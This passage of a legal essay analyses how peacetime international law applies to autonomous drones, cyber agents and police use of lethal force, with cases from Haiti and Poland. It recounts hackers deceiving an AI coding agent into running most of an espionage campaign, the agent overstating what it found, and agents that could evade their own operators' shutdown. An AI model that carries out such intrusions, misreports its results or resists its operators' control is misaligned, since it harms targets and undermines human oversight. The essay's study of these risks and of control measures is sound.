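The rule could apply to Belarus, from which many of the drones entered Poland in 2025, if Belarus knew of the flights and could have stopped them. It applies only if the state knows about the harmful act, and it requires only reasonable steps, which need not succeed. Governments disagree about whether it is binding in cyberspace. A drone launched from a ship on the high seas does not come from any state's territory, but the country where the ship is registered has duties of its own.

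### Whether autonomy hides the sender

Autonomy removes some of the usual evidence of who sent an aircraft. Investigators can trace a radio link to a pilot, but the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antennas for such a link. An autonomous drone also has no pilot to capture. When an American U-2 spy plane went missing over the Soviet Union in May 1960, the United States said it had been studying the weather, and had to abandon that story when the Soviet Union revealed that it had captured the pilot. A state that sends an autonomous drone can also blame a software fault, but that is a good excuse only if the law requires intent.

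An autonomous machine has to carry its instructions with it. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could examine a drone's computer and the types of target it had learned to recognize. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* that cyber tools such as Stuxnet are also programmed in advance for a particular task. Such material is good evidence of what a machine was for, which helps to answer a claim that it malfunctioned. It is weaker evidence of who sent the machine, since other states can buy the same parts and copy the same code.

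Logs and test records would show what the sender could have foreseen, but the sender usually holds them. If an attacker rents an AI model from a foreign company, however, that company may keep records, as Anthropic did in the espionage campaign it disclosed. A court might extend the reasoning of the Corfu Channel case and draw inferences against a state that withholds its logs, though no court has yet done so for an autonomous system.

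Autonomy probably makes attribution harder when the machine gets away and easier when the victim recovers it. The swarm in operation (a) flew home, so the neighbor would have radar tracks and perhaps some photographs, not much more evidence than Denmark had.

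## Cyber operations that fall short of force

Most hostile cyber operations injure nobody and break nothing, so the ban on force does not cover them, but two other rules might. States must respect one another's sovereignty, and they must not coerce one another in matters that each has the right to decide for itself. Schmitt (2020) writes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that these are the rules cyber operations are most likely to break.

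### Sovereignty

A military aircraft that enters a country's airspace without permission violates its sovereignty even if it touches nothing. Governments disagree about whether the same is true of software that enters a country's computers. The table applies the positions described by Schmitt and Haataja to two operations against a foreign power company.

| Position | Copying the company's files | Freezing its billing system for a day |
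|---|---|---|
| Britain: sovereignty is not a separate rule in cyberspace | No breach | No breach, unless it amounts to intervention or force |
| New Zealand: sovereignty is a rule, but not every intrusion or effect breaks it | Probably no breach | Unclear |
| Tallinn Manual experts: at least damage, injury or a permanent loss of function breaks it | No breach | Disputed |
| France and Iran: any unauthorized entry seems to break it | Breach | Breach |

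Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, set out the British view in a 2018 speech. He accepted that sovereignty is a fundamental principle but denied that it contains a specific ban on interfering with foreign networks. A US Defense Department memo took a similar position in 2017, but Haataja reports that the United States has since moved away from it. When NATO's 2020 cyber doctrine treated sovereignty as a rule, Britain entered a reservation.

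Schmitt thinks the majority has the better case because treaties, state practice and court decisions all support a binding rule. The French version outlaws every intrusion, including France's own, and Schmitt suspects that this may put other states off. Under the British view, however, Britain cannot say that a state has broken international law by sending an agent into British networks if the agent coerces nobody.

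An operation can also violate sovereignty without damaging anything if it interferes with work that only a government may do, such as collecting taxes, holding elections or enforcing the law. Schmitt's example is software that finds and disrupts the computers of one candidate's campaign. Police also violate sovereignty if their software breaks into criminals' computers in another state without permission, because only that state may authorize police work on its territory.

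On most views, the swarm in operation (a) broke the law when it crossed the border to photograph transformers, but a program that copied the same plans from the power company's server would not have. The law clearly prohibits entering another state's airspace without permission, but governments have not agreed on a comparable rule for networks. The legal difference would be the same if people controlled the drones and the program directly.

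### Coercion

The ban on intervention is less controversial. A UN expert group confirmed in 2015 that it applies in cyberspace, and the General Assembly endorsed the group's report. Under the International Court of Justice's Nicaragua judgment, an operation violates the ban only if it uses coercion and bears on a matter that states may decide freely, such as their economic system or foreign policy.

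The Dutch government describes coercion as compelling a state to act, or not to act, against its own choice. Influence alone is not coercion. In Schmitt's view, changing the vote count in an election is coercive, but spreading lies beforehand is not necessarily so, because voters can still choose.

Most of the Tallinn experts think coercion must be designed to force the victim to act or refrain from acting. A minority think the victim only has to lose control of the matter, and Australia's definition is closer to this view. The difference matters for hidden sabotage, where the victim does not know anyone is putting pressure on it. Haataja considers Stuxnet coercive even though Iran was unaware of it at the time.

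Schmitt and Haataja agree that intervention requires intent and that a violation of sovereignty does not. The difference matters for autonomous tools. Schmitt imagines a state that sends software to steal vaccine research during a pandemic. The laboratories discover the theft and stop work to check their data, which delays the vaccine. The state did not intend the delay, so the theft was not an intervention, although the victim lost as much time as it would have from a deliberate delay. The theft may still have violated the victim's sovereignty if the laboratories were working for the government, since responding to a pandemic is a governmental task.

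### When a spying tool starts to disrupt

International law has no general ban on espionage. States punish foreign spies under their own criminal law, but the usual view is that peacetime spying does not in itself violate the other state's rights. On that view, a government may send software into a foreign ministry's network to read its email, as long as the software does nothing else. Some scholars, including Buchan, disagree.

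An autonomous tool may go beyond its original task without a new order. Schmitt describes software that a state sends to map a foreign computer system, without intending harm, and that unexpectedly damages the system. Haataja's hypothetical defense program, Chaos, is designed to change tasks on its own. While it only traces an attack back to state B, it is spying, and few governments would object on legal grounds. When it goes on to disable the computers it has found, it probably violates state B's sovereignty, even though no person in state A has made a further decision.

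If a state's spying tool causes disruption by mistake, the state is responsible for the disruption as well as the spying, because officials chose to launch the tool and a violation of sovereignty does not require intent. Schmitt argues that a state with less control over its operation should bear more of the risk, because otherwise the victim of an error would have no right to compensation.

The law does not require anyone to approve a cyber operation's change from reading data to disrupting systems. It only makes the state liable after the disruption, and a government that expects never to be identified has little reason to worry about liability.

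### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

The best-known real case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic found in September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The roughly thirty targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (Lieber Institute, *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law*, 2026). Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

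The hackers deceived Anthropic's coding agent about the purpose of the work, and it carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign, according to the Anthropic figures in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). They approved the move from scouting to breaking in, for example, and decided which data to take. The agent also overstated its findings and sometimes reported having passwords that did not work or secrets that turned out to be public.

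Legally, the timing of the human decisions matters more than the percentage, because a person still approved the break-ins, and France considers a break-in itself a breach of sovereignty.

Outside researchers doubted that the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic said. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports two of their objections: that current agents were not capable of such attacks and that the success rate was low. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took a middle position, saying that human orchestration "still anchors key elements" (quoted in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025)).

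The objection about capability is much weaker now. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a newer Anthropic model had completed a simulated 32-step network intrusion, though it struggled against a hardened and actively defended network. *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Csernatoni and Pawlak 2026), describes the test. The test cannot show how much an older model did in 2025, but agents can clearly do this kind of work now.

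IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the alarm on people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. His claim is about motives and does not show that Anthropic's account was wrong.

The attribution to China is harder to check. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but The Star notes that Anthropic did not explain in its report how it had identified the hackers or name the targets. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, objected to "accusations made without evidence". Anthropic's judgment deserves some weight because, unlike outsiders, it could see the hackers' accounts and what they typed. However, "state-sponsored" is not a legal category. China is legally responsible for what its own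 employees do, but if the hackers were contractors, the stricter test for proxies applies, and paying them would not be enough to make China responsible.

Even if China was responsible, most governments would probably conclude that the campaign broke no rule of international law. Nothing in the public account suggests damage that would amount to force, and nobody tried to coerce a government. Copying files violates sovereignty in the view of France and Iran, but probably not in the view of the other governments. The hackers almost certainly committed crimes under the domestic law of the countries they targeted. These conclusions would be the same if people had done all the work by hand.

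Later cases involved less human supervision. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the next step after the campaign Anthropic disclosed. Google considers an attack by Russian-speaking hackers the first to be fully automated, but no public finding ties it to a state, and speaking Russian does not make the hackers agents of Russia. The case is therefore a matter for the police, and the rules on sovereignty and intervention are harder to apply to it than to the other operations, unless it turns out that a government directed the hackers or knowingly let them use its territory.

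### Automated counter-hacking

A victim state that hacks back by disabling computers abroad will usually violate another state's sovereignty. Its main justification is that the hack-back is a countermeasure, meant to make the state responsible for the attack stop breaking international law or make amends. A countermeasure need not be the same kind of act as the attack or target the machines that the attack came from.

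To see whether software could meet the conditions, suppose hackers shut down part of state A's power grid at three in the morning, when no official is awake. State A's defensive software traces the attack to a server in state B and disables the server four seconds later.

State B must already have broken international law. Shutting down a grid probably qualifies, but on most views reading the power company's files does not. The software would have to tell spying from disruption, which human engineers often find hard. Under the French view, a state could treat a mere intrusion as a breach and respond, but its own hack-back would need a justification each time. Under the British view, entering a foreign network is not a breach, so a mild hack-back might need no justification at all.

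**Attribution.** A state may take countermeasures only against another state. The server behind an attack may belong to criminals, or to a clinic whose computers the hackers had taken over. The International Law Commission says that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril", and most of the Tallinn Manual experts agree that an honest mistake is no excuse. They would excuse a reasonable mistake in self-defense, since failing to answer an armed attack can be disastrous. Oddly, this gives a state more room for error when it uses force in self-defense than when it takes milder countermeasures.

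**Notice.** The Commission's Articles on State Responsibility require the victim to call on the other state to stop, to announce its countermeasures and to offer to negotiate. On a strict reading, this rules out any automatic reply. But the Articles also allow urgent countermeasures, and France, the Netherlands, the United States and Britain all reject a duty to warn when a warning would defeat the measure or reveal secret capabilities. Schmitt concludes that a state may act without notice if it can explain why it had to. Replying within four seconds without notice is easy to justify while the grid is going down, but much harder if the attack had already ended.

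Proportionality requires that the harm to state B not be excessive compared with the harm to state A. The software has to estimate both within seconds, and state A cannot plead ignorance if the disabled server also hosted a hospital's records.

A countermeasure should be reversible as far as possible, so that both states can return to normal relations afterward, and it may not serve as punishment. Programmers can build in reversibility fairly easily, for example by having the software suspend a server instead of erasing it and release it when the attack stops.

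If state A's reply spreads to state C, which did nothing, state A cannot defend the damage there as a countermeasure. It might plead necessity instead, which it can do without knowing who the attacker is. But necessity requires a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, no other way to avert it, and no serious harm to the essential interests of others. Schmitt thinks a program would need very careful design to stay within those limits, partly because the law does not define the terms well.

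An automatic reply could be lawful only in narrow cases, such as an ongoing attack on a vital service by a state that the victim has already identified. Software that blocks the traffic or repairs the victim's own network needs no special legal justification, because it has no effect abroad.

Governments may also delegate counter-hacking to companies. Just Security describes a US memo from 2026 that sets up a program for private firms to run cyber operations on the government's behalf and does not exclude AI agents. If the United States instructs a firm to run such an operation, it is responsible for the operation as if its own officials had carried it out.

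### Whether speed should loosen the rules

Peter Margulies, a law professor at Roger Williams University, worries that a strict proportionality test rewards whoever attacks first. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, proposes a bargain. A victim state would get a "margin of appreciation", meaning that others would judge the size of its reply with some leniency. There is a precedent in a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France, which accepted that judging the proportionality of countermeasures involves approximation. In return, the state would have to take four kinds of precautions whenever they are feasible:

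- Map an adversary's network before any incident, so that the software knows what it might hit.
- Rely on more than one algorithm or sensor, which will often include a second system that watches the first.
- Help to repair needless damage afterward, for instance by supplying a software patch, including to third countries.
- Regularly review how the software performs in the field.

Margulies accepts that a duty to take these precautions is still emerging in the law of countermeasures, but he considers it existing law that taking them counts as evidence of due care.

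The proposal moves most of the human judgment to the weeks before an attack, when people have time to think. That is sensible, but the first precaution makes spying on a possible adversary a duty. The adversary will find foreign software in its networks and cannot know that it is there as a precaution. The proposal is also lenient only about the severity of the software's action. It does not excuse a state that hits the wrong country, and software is more likely to get attribution wrong than any other condition.

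Schmitt concludes that autonomy creates few new problems for the rules on sovereignty and intervention, and that the difficulty of predicting what a tool will do raises "dilemmas of fact, not law". Haataja agrees that the legal issues are not new but considers automatic hack-backs riskier than offensive tools. The designers of an offensive tool usually know the target and the intended effects in advance, whereas a hack-back program has to assess an unfamiliar attack as it happens. Designers lose much of that advantage when an offensive tool receives only a goal and works out the steps itself. Haataja recommends rigorous testing, software that erases itself after a set time, and limits on where it can spread.

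Scholars at a November 2025 workshop split along similar lines, according to the Lieber Institute. Some said AI changes the degree of cyber operations but not their kind, so existing law is generally sufficient. Others answered that attacks may soon be too frequent for states to keep up with, and that legal conclusions will need revisiting.

Schmitt is right that no rule changes when software takes over, but his distinction between fact and law matters less in practice than it seems to. If a state may disable a foreign server only when it knows who is behind the attack, and its software cannot find that out in four seconds, the law limits what the state may automate. Premise 2 of the gap argument, that peacetime law does not limit autonomy, is therefore wrong about automated counter-hacking. As with self-defense, though, the limit applies to the state that responds.

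### Agents that run whole campaigns

In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published an assessment of what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. Its researchers, who summarized the assessment in the Just Security article that introduced the idea of an agentic implant, use the term for systems that could run, from start to finish, an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and a budget of at least a million dollars. They point out that leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking tests until mid-2025 and about 60 percent by late that year. The newer model that the UK institute tested in April 2026 reached 73 percent on the institute's own expert-level challenges. The researchers think fully autonomous systems could be feasible before 2030, though they concede that extrapolating a trend has obvious limits.

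The main fears about autonomous cyber agents are escalation and loss of control. States have kept most cyber operations below the level of a serious crisis, partly because people could pause or abort them. An agent that spread into nuclear control systems, or only seemed to be targeting them, could cause a crisis before anyone had time to explain. An agent that can evade defenders may also be hard for its own operators to switch off.

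Csernatoni and Pawlak reach similar conclusions from a European perspective. They accept that states remain responsible for the agents they deploy, but expect this responsibility to become much harder to prove. They also object that European rules mostly require checks before a product goes on sale, even though an agent's behavior changes with the data and tools it encounters later.

The remedies overlap:

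- **Limits on targets.** Both want states to keep autonomous agents away from nuclear command systems and critical civilian infrastructure. Csernatoni and Pawlak also name hospitals.
- **Approval.** Both want senior political approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk operations.
- **Control after launch.** The think tank recommends software that checks an agent for tampering or drift, and a fail-safe that shuts it down. Csernatoni and Pawlak want organizations that use agents to log what they do, report failures and be able to suspend them.
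- **Help for weak defenders.** Both mention utilities and health care, which often lack the staff to keep up.

The think tank expects a general treaty ban to fail because the capability is too useful to states. Csernatoni and Pawlak, by contrast, want the EU to push for international limits like those under discussion for autonomous weapons, but they doubt that Europe will have much influence unless it builds up its own capabilities.

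Requiring approval would be a real change, especially in the United States, where the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons excludes cyber systems. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defense and disruption. But approval at launch would not be enough, because a minister could approve a spying agent that only reads files, and months later the agent could shut something down. Preventing that requires either a second approval before the agent changes anything or an agent that is technically unable to make changes.

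### The port agent

The agent in operation (c) has broken into a foreign port's network and is waiting there, but it has changed nothing. France and Iran would say the sender has already violated the port state's sovereignty. Britain would say the sender has broken no rule, and most other governments would probably agree for now. The operation is not intervention, because nobody is pressing the port's government to do anything.

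If the agent stops the cranes, the legality depends on the effects and the purpose. Wrecking them would violate sovereignty on almost any view except the British one, and might also be a use of force. Whether freezing them for a day violates sovereignty is disputed, unless the gates also close and customs officers cannot collect duties, which would interfere with government functions. Schmitt discusses a similar case, a ransomware attack by one state on another's only international port. He treats this as intervention if the attacker wants to force the country to ship its goods through the attacker's own network, but not if it only wants money.

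Suppose the agent freezes the cranes because its software misclassified an engineer's routine maintenance as an attempt to remove it. The sender did not intend to coerce anyone, so it has not intervened, but it may still have violated sovereignty. If the sender's government then learns what has happened and leaves the cranes frozen to win a trade concession, the intervention begins with that decision.

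The port's state may delete the agent whenever it is found. It may also trace the agent back to its sender, since that is only spying in return. Unless it shares the French view, it may not disable the sender's computers while the agent is only waiting, because there is no breach of law to respond to. Premise 2 is therefore close to true for software that only watches, and a state may make such software as autonomous as it likes. If the software can also stop the cranes, its sender has a legal reason to keep control of it, though perhaps not a strong one if nobody can trace it back to the sender.

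## Human rights law and the use of weapons outside armed conflict

Human rights law puts the most direct peacetime limit on killing by machine, because the legality of each killing depends on what the victim was doing at that moment. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds most states, forbids them to take anyone's life "arbitrarily". States may suspend some rights in an emergency, but not the right to life. That right also applies in war, where IHL determines which killings are arbitrary, while the law-enforcement standard determines this outside armed conflict.

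### The law-enforcement standard

The standard comes from two UN documents for police, a code of conduct from 1979 and a set of principles on firearms from 1990. Neither is a treaty, but courts and UN bodies use them to interpret the right to life. Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), divides the standard into three conditions, all of which an officer must meet:

- Force must be necessary. For firearms, this generally means that somebody faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury.
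- Force must be proportionate to the threat, and officers must keep the harm as small as they can.
- Lethal force is a last resort. An officer may shoot to kill only when nothing milder would save a life.

Courts also examine the decisions that led to a shooting. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, whom they believed to be about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three had no weapons or detonator on them. In the 1995 McCann case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed they had to shoot. By ten votes to nine, it still found that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the planners had passed on guesses as facts and had let the suspects enter Gibraltar. The same reasoning could apply to the people who test and launch an autonomous weapon.

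To compare the standard with IHL, we can apply both to a case in which a pilot watches a man through the camera of a drone carrying a small explosive charge. The man fights for an armed group and owns a rifle.

| What the man is doing | If his group is party to an armed conflict with the pilot's state | Outside armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping at home | The pilot may strike | The pilot may not strike; police may arrest him |
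| Walking down a street with the rifle on his back | The pilot may strike | The pilot may not strike unless he is about to use it |
| Aiming at a passing bus | The pilot may strike | The pilot may strike if nothing milder would stop him in time |
| Kneeling with his hands up | The pilot may not strike | The pilot may not strike |

The rules for bystanders also differ. In armed conflict, a pilot may accept some civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage, but police have almost no such allowance. After Russian aircraft bombed the Chechen village of Katyr-Yurt in February 2000, the European Court of Human Rights judged the attack by peacetime standards because Russia had not declared a state of emergency. It held that using heavy bombs in a populated area was incompatible with the caution expected of police in a democracy.

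### Whether a machine could meet the standard

Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon could hardly ever meet these conditions. To judge necessity, an officer reads a person's intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and context, which software may misread. People may also behave oddly in front of a machine, which could mistake their fear for a threat. Proportionality requires judgment in situations no programmer foresaw, and some reluctance to kill. Force is a last resort only if somebody first tried to talk the suspect down. The organization also argues that even perfect software would violate human dignity by reducing a person to data points and killing on that basis.

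The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, is slightly less categorical. It says states should not develop autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment, in war or peace, unless they have established that such weapons respect the right to life. But it says police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at protests.

Police officers also misread people, panic and kill unlawfully. Human Rights Watch replies that people can respect the rights of others and understand the consequences when they don't, while machines can do neither. This is a good reply on accountability, but it will not satisfy someone who mainly wants fewer wrongful deaths, because that depends on error rates, and nobody has good data on those rates for armed robots.

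An officer may shoot in self-defense when threatened with a knife, but a robot has no life to defend, so only danger to other people could justify its use of lethal force. The law would therefore require a robot to wait longer than an officer before firing.

Human Rights Watch's argument is weakest in its forecasts about technology. In April 2025 the organization saw little prospect of a machine that could defuse a standoff as a person can. Software now converses fluently, so a drone with a loudspeaker could at least give a warning and wait for an answer, though it is less clear whether a frightened gunman would listen.

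A stronger version of the argument holds however good the software gets. The law-enforcement standard requires a judgment about a particular person at a particular moment. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision comes earlier, when the user launches it, likely without knowing who or what it will strike, as the ICRC notes in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026). The user therefore cannot have judged that killing that person was necessary.

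In 1971 Iowa's supreme court ruled on a crude version of this problem. A couple had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse, and it badly wounded a trespasser. The court upheld his award of damages because owners may not do through a device what they could not lawfully do in person. On that reasoning, a device that fired only at people who were actually trying to kill might be lawful, but whoever set it up would bear the whole risk of a mistake. The same reasoning rules out weapons that identify people by heat or shape. It may allow a few narrow uses, such as software that disables a truck as it drives into a crowd.

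### Whether the duty follows a weapon abroad

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights clearly applies when a state kills someone on its own territory. But gray-zone operations mostly happen in another country or at sea, and human rights treaties protect only people within a state's jurisdiction. It is disputed whether a drone strike brings the people it kills within that jurisdiction when the state has no other control over them.

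The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the members of the Council of Europe, began with a strict view. In April 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. In the 2001 Banković case, the judges rejected a claim by relatives and a survivor, because bombing people does not by itself bring them within the attacker's jurisdiction. Later judgments found jurisdiction where a state controls a person even though it does not control the territory:

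- French sailors boarded a Cambodian-registered ship on the high seas because they suspected it of carrying drugs. In Medvedyev (2010), the Court held that the crew were within French jurisdiction, since France had full control of the ship.
- British soldiers killed civilians in Basra, Iraq, while Britain was responsible for security there. The Court found jurisdiction in Al-Skeini (2011).
- Two men poisoned the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006. In Carter (2021), the Court held Russia responsible and treated the targeted killing as physical power over the victim's life.

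In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had no jurisdiction over the people it bombed and shelled during its five-day war with Georgia in 2008, because no state has control over individuals amid the chaos of open fighting. In July 2025 it limited that exception and held Russia responsible for its planned attacks across Ukraine. The Court's judgments are hard to reconcile, because a state must respect the right to life of a man it poisons abroad, while its duty to the residents of a street it bombs may depend on how chaotic the battle was.

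The UN Human Rights Committee takes the broader view that a state must protect the right to life of anyone whose life its activities affect directly and in a reasonably foreseeable way, wherever that person is. In 2021, it found that Italy had failed to protect the right to life of migrants whose boat sank in Malta's search-and-rescue zone. The Committee's interpretations carry weight but are not binding.

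The United States holds that the Covenant does not apply abroad. Under Article 2, a state owes its rights to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and American governments since 1995 have held that a person must meet both conditions. The Committee thinks either is enough, and the International Court of Justice found in 2004 that the Covenant can apply outside a state's territory. In 2010 Harold Koh, a State Department lawyer, concluded in an internal memo that the American position was untenable, but the government kept it.

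The American reading follows the grammar, but it has a strange consequence. US territorial waters extend twelve nautical miles from the coast, so a killing that violates the Covenant eleven miles off Florida would not violate it thirteen miles off. Customary law also forbids arbitrary killing and has no such territorial clause, although states also disagree about where it applies.

In operation (b), the uncrewed patrol boat sinks a speedboat on the high seas. Under the European cases, the speedboat's crew were probably within the sender's jurisdiction, because firing on one chosen boat at close range resembles Carter more than Banković. The sender's lawyers would answer that nobody had boarded the speedboat and that a machine at sea does not exercise control over anyone. Under the Committee's view, the duty plainly applies, because the deaths resulted directly and foreseeably from sending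 an armed boat to act on a profile. Under the American view, the Covenant does not apply.

If the duty applies, the sender has clearly breached it, because speed, heading and hull shape don't show a threat to anyone's life and the boat gave no warning. Volker Türk, the head of the UN human rights office (OHCHR), similarly concluded that the American boat strikes violate human rights law (*UN Human Rights Spokesperson Ravina Shamdasani on US attacks on boats*, 2025).

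Premise 2 of the gap argument is therefore false for lethal force against people wherever human rights law applies. Unlike the conditions on self-defense and countermeasures, human rights law's limit on such force binds the state that sends the weapon. But a government that takes the American view can still accept the premise for operations abroad.

### Drone strikes on gangs in Haiti

Human rights law clearly applies in Haiti because the state is using weapons on its own territory. On March 1, 2025, a task force created by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé began attacking gangs with small explosive drones, mostly in the capital, Port-au-Prince. It works with Vectus Global, a private military company run by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater. Nearly 200 foreign contractors take part, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). Troops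 from El Salvador who arrived in late October 2026 also use explosive drones, while a separate UN-authorized force says it flies only reconnaissance drones.

Very little of this drone use in Haiti is autonomous. A pilot wearing a headset watches the drone's video feed and steers it until it explodes. Haiti is not unusual in this, since experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) in August knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon used directly against people. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people, but its intended targets were apparently propane tanks.

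Drones killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations in Haiti up to January 21, 2026, according to a Human Rights Watch report quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). That is an average of almost nine deaths per operation. The dead included at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to gangs and 17 children. In Ukraine a similar drone usually kills one person, and Il Post suggests that Haiti's crowded neighborhoods explain the difference.

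If the drones explode in crowds, a 95 percent share of gang members among the dead is surprising. Operations that use several drones against gatherings of gang members may explain part of this. But the UN mission in Haiti, BINUH, found that 24 percent of the people killed or injured in security operations in early 2026 had no link to gangs. The high share of gang members among drone deaths may partly reflect how readily the dead are counted as gang members.

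No comparable total exists for the months since January. The UN's count of 4,595 deaths in the first ten months of 2026 covers all armed violence, including killings by gangs, police and vigilantes, according to The Rio Times' *UN Counts 4,595 Killed in Haiti This Year* (2026). Il Post reports that drone attacks have slowed because gangs have left some central neighborhoods.

The best-known strike took place on September 20, 2025, in the Simon Pelé neighborhood. Two drones hit the birthday celebration of a gang leader known as Djouma, according to *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), an investigation by the Haitian human rights group RNDDH. Children were among the casualties. Counts of the dead differ, and one research organization reported 15 civilians killed, including eight children.

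This was almost certainly unlawful under the law-enforcement standard. In *Haiti UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach*, OHCHR said that "some, or even most" of the campaign's drone and helicopter attacks could be targeted killings, because the attackers had apparently chosen their victims in advance. It found no sign that Haitian courts had investigated, and said states are responsible for the security companies they hire. Human Rights Watch found that people in videos of the strikes, some of them armed, posed no apparent imminent threat to life, according to Peoples Dispatch (2026). Canada's national police, which had donated surveillance drones to Haiti on condition that it not use them to kill, said the task force had "no legal authorities", in a statement carried by The San Juan Daily Star.

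Haiti's best defense is that human rights law also obliges a state to protect people from murder. Gangs killed 164 civilians in and around Kenscoff, south of the capital, in July and August 2026, and police could not simply go in and arrest the gang members. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police capture a strategic checkpoint nearby. But the standard requires that the person killed posed a threat, and a gang's general record of murder does not show that one of its members was about to kill anyone.

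The analysis changes if Haiti is in an armed conflict with the gangs. War Watch, a project of the Geneva Academy, concluded that it is, at least with Viv Ansanm, a gang coalition that holds 85 to 90 percent of the capital. *Haiti's Gang Violence and the Armed Conflict Threshold* (Lieber Institute, 2026), written by lawyers involved in the project, defends that conclusion. It cites thousands of deaths a year and, as evidence of organization, sub-commanders who enforce discipline, shared financing, and coordinated attacks on state institutions in February 2024, timed for the day the prime minister went to Nairobi to arrange a foreign security force. It argues that the coalition also meets the higher threshold of Additional Protocol II.

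The Security Council's 2025 resolution on Haiti, the UN's human rights reports and Human Rights Watch all apply only human rights law, and the ICRC's public wording fits that view. These bodies mostly assume the view is correct, while the War Watch lawyers give reasons for disagreeing. War Watch has the better case, because Viv Ansanm fights back and holds territory, unlike the cartels targeted in the boat strikes.

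If War Watch is right, strikes on Viv Ansanm's fighters are lawful in principle, and most of the killings may have been acts of war rather than extrajudicial executions. Children make up as much as half of the coalition by some estimates, and even a child forced to fight is a lawful target while taking a direct part in hostilities. The strike on the party would still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians was excessive. Many smaller gangs are probably not party to any conflict, so a pilot may need to know which gang a man belongs to before knowing which law applies, and software that recognizes men with rifles could not identify their gang.

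### Shooting down drones in peacetime

A state needs much less justification to destroy a drone over its own territory than an aircraft with people on board, because a drone has no right to life. Germany's Constitutional Court made this distinction in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground violated the passengers' dignity, but it did not object to shooting down an aircraft with nobody on board.

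European governments have since written rules for drones:

- Lithuania's parliament voted in September 2025 to let the army shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace.
- In Poland, the operational commander of the armed forces decides whether to fire.
- Germany's cabinet approved a stricter bill in January 2025. Soldiers could fire only if a drone appeared to threaten lives or a critical facility and nothing else would stop it. The bill lapsed with that year's election, but the next government took up the idea again.

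The German bill resembles the law-enforcement standard, while the Lithuanian rule requires only a violation of airspace. The difference matters to people on the ground, because an interceptor that misses can hit them or their homes. One probably damaged the house near Lublin. In September 2025, Romanian pilots followed a Russian drone that stayed in Romanian airspace for about fifty minutes. They had authority to fire but held back because of the risk to people below.

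An autonomous interceptor would have to make that decision itself, or its user would have to make it in advance. Poland and Romania began deploying the American system Merops in late 2025. Its small drones can use AI to steer toward a target when an enemy jams their radio and satellite signals. Under the ICRC's definition, such an interceptor is an autonomous weapon only if the software, not a person, picks the target.

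The software can also mistake a small plane for a drone, as witnesses in Denmark probably did in 2025. An interceptor that made that mistake could kill a pilot, and a court would then ask, as in McCann, whether the planners had allowed for this error. A state can reduce the risk by using such interceptors only in closed airspace and away from towns. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. That ban would not cover interceptors, but the state would still have to protect people in nearby planes and on the ground.

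## Military AI rules and how far they reach outside armed conflict

Premise 3 of the gap argument is that military AI rules apply only in armed conflict. Whether this is true depends on the rules' scope clauses, which determine when and to whom they apply. No treaty in force regulates military AI by name. The closest things to one are a text under negotiation in Geneva, older treaties on particular weapons, the duty to review new weapons, a US directive and several voluntary declarations.

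### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's expert group on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

Article 1 of the Convention originally covered conflicts between states and certain wars of national liberation. A 2001 amendment added non-international armed conflicts for the states that accept it. The amended article expressly excludes riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence", because these are not armed conflicts.

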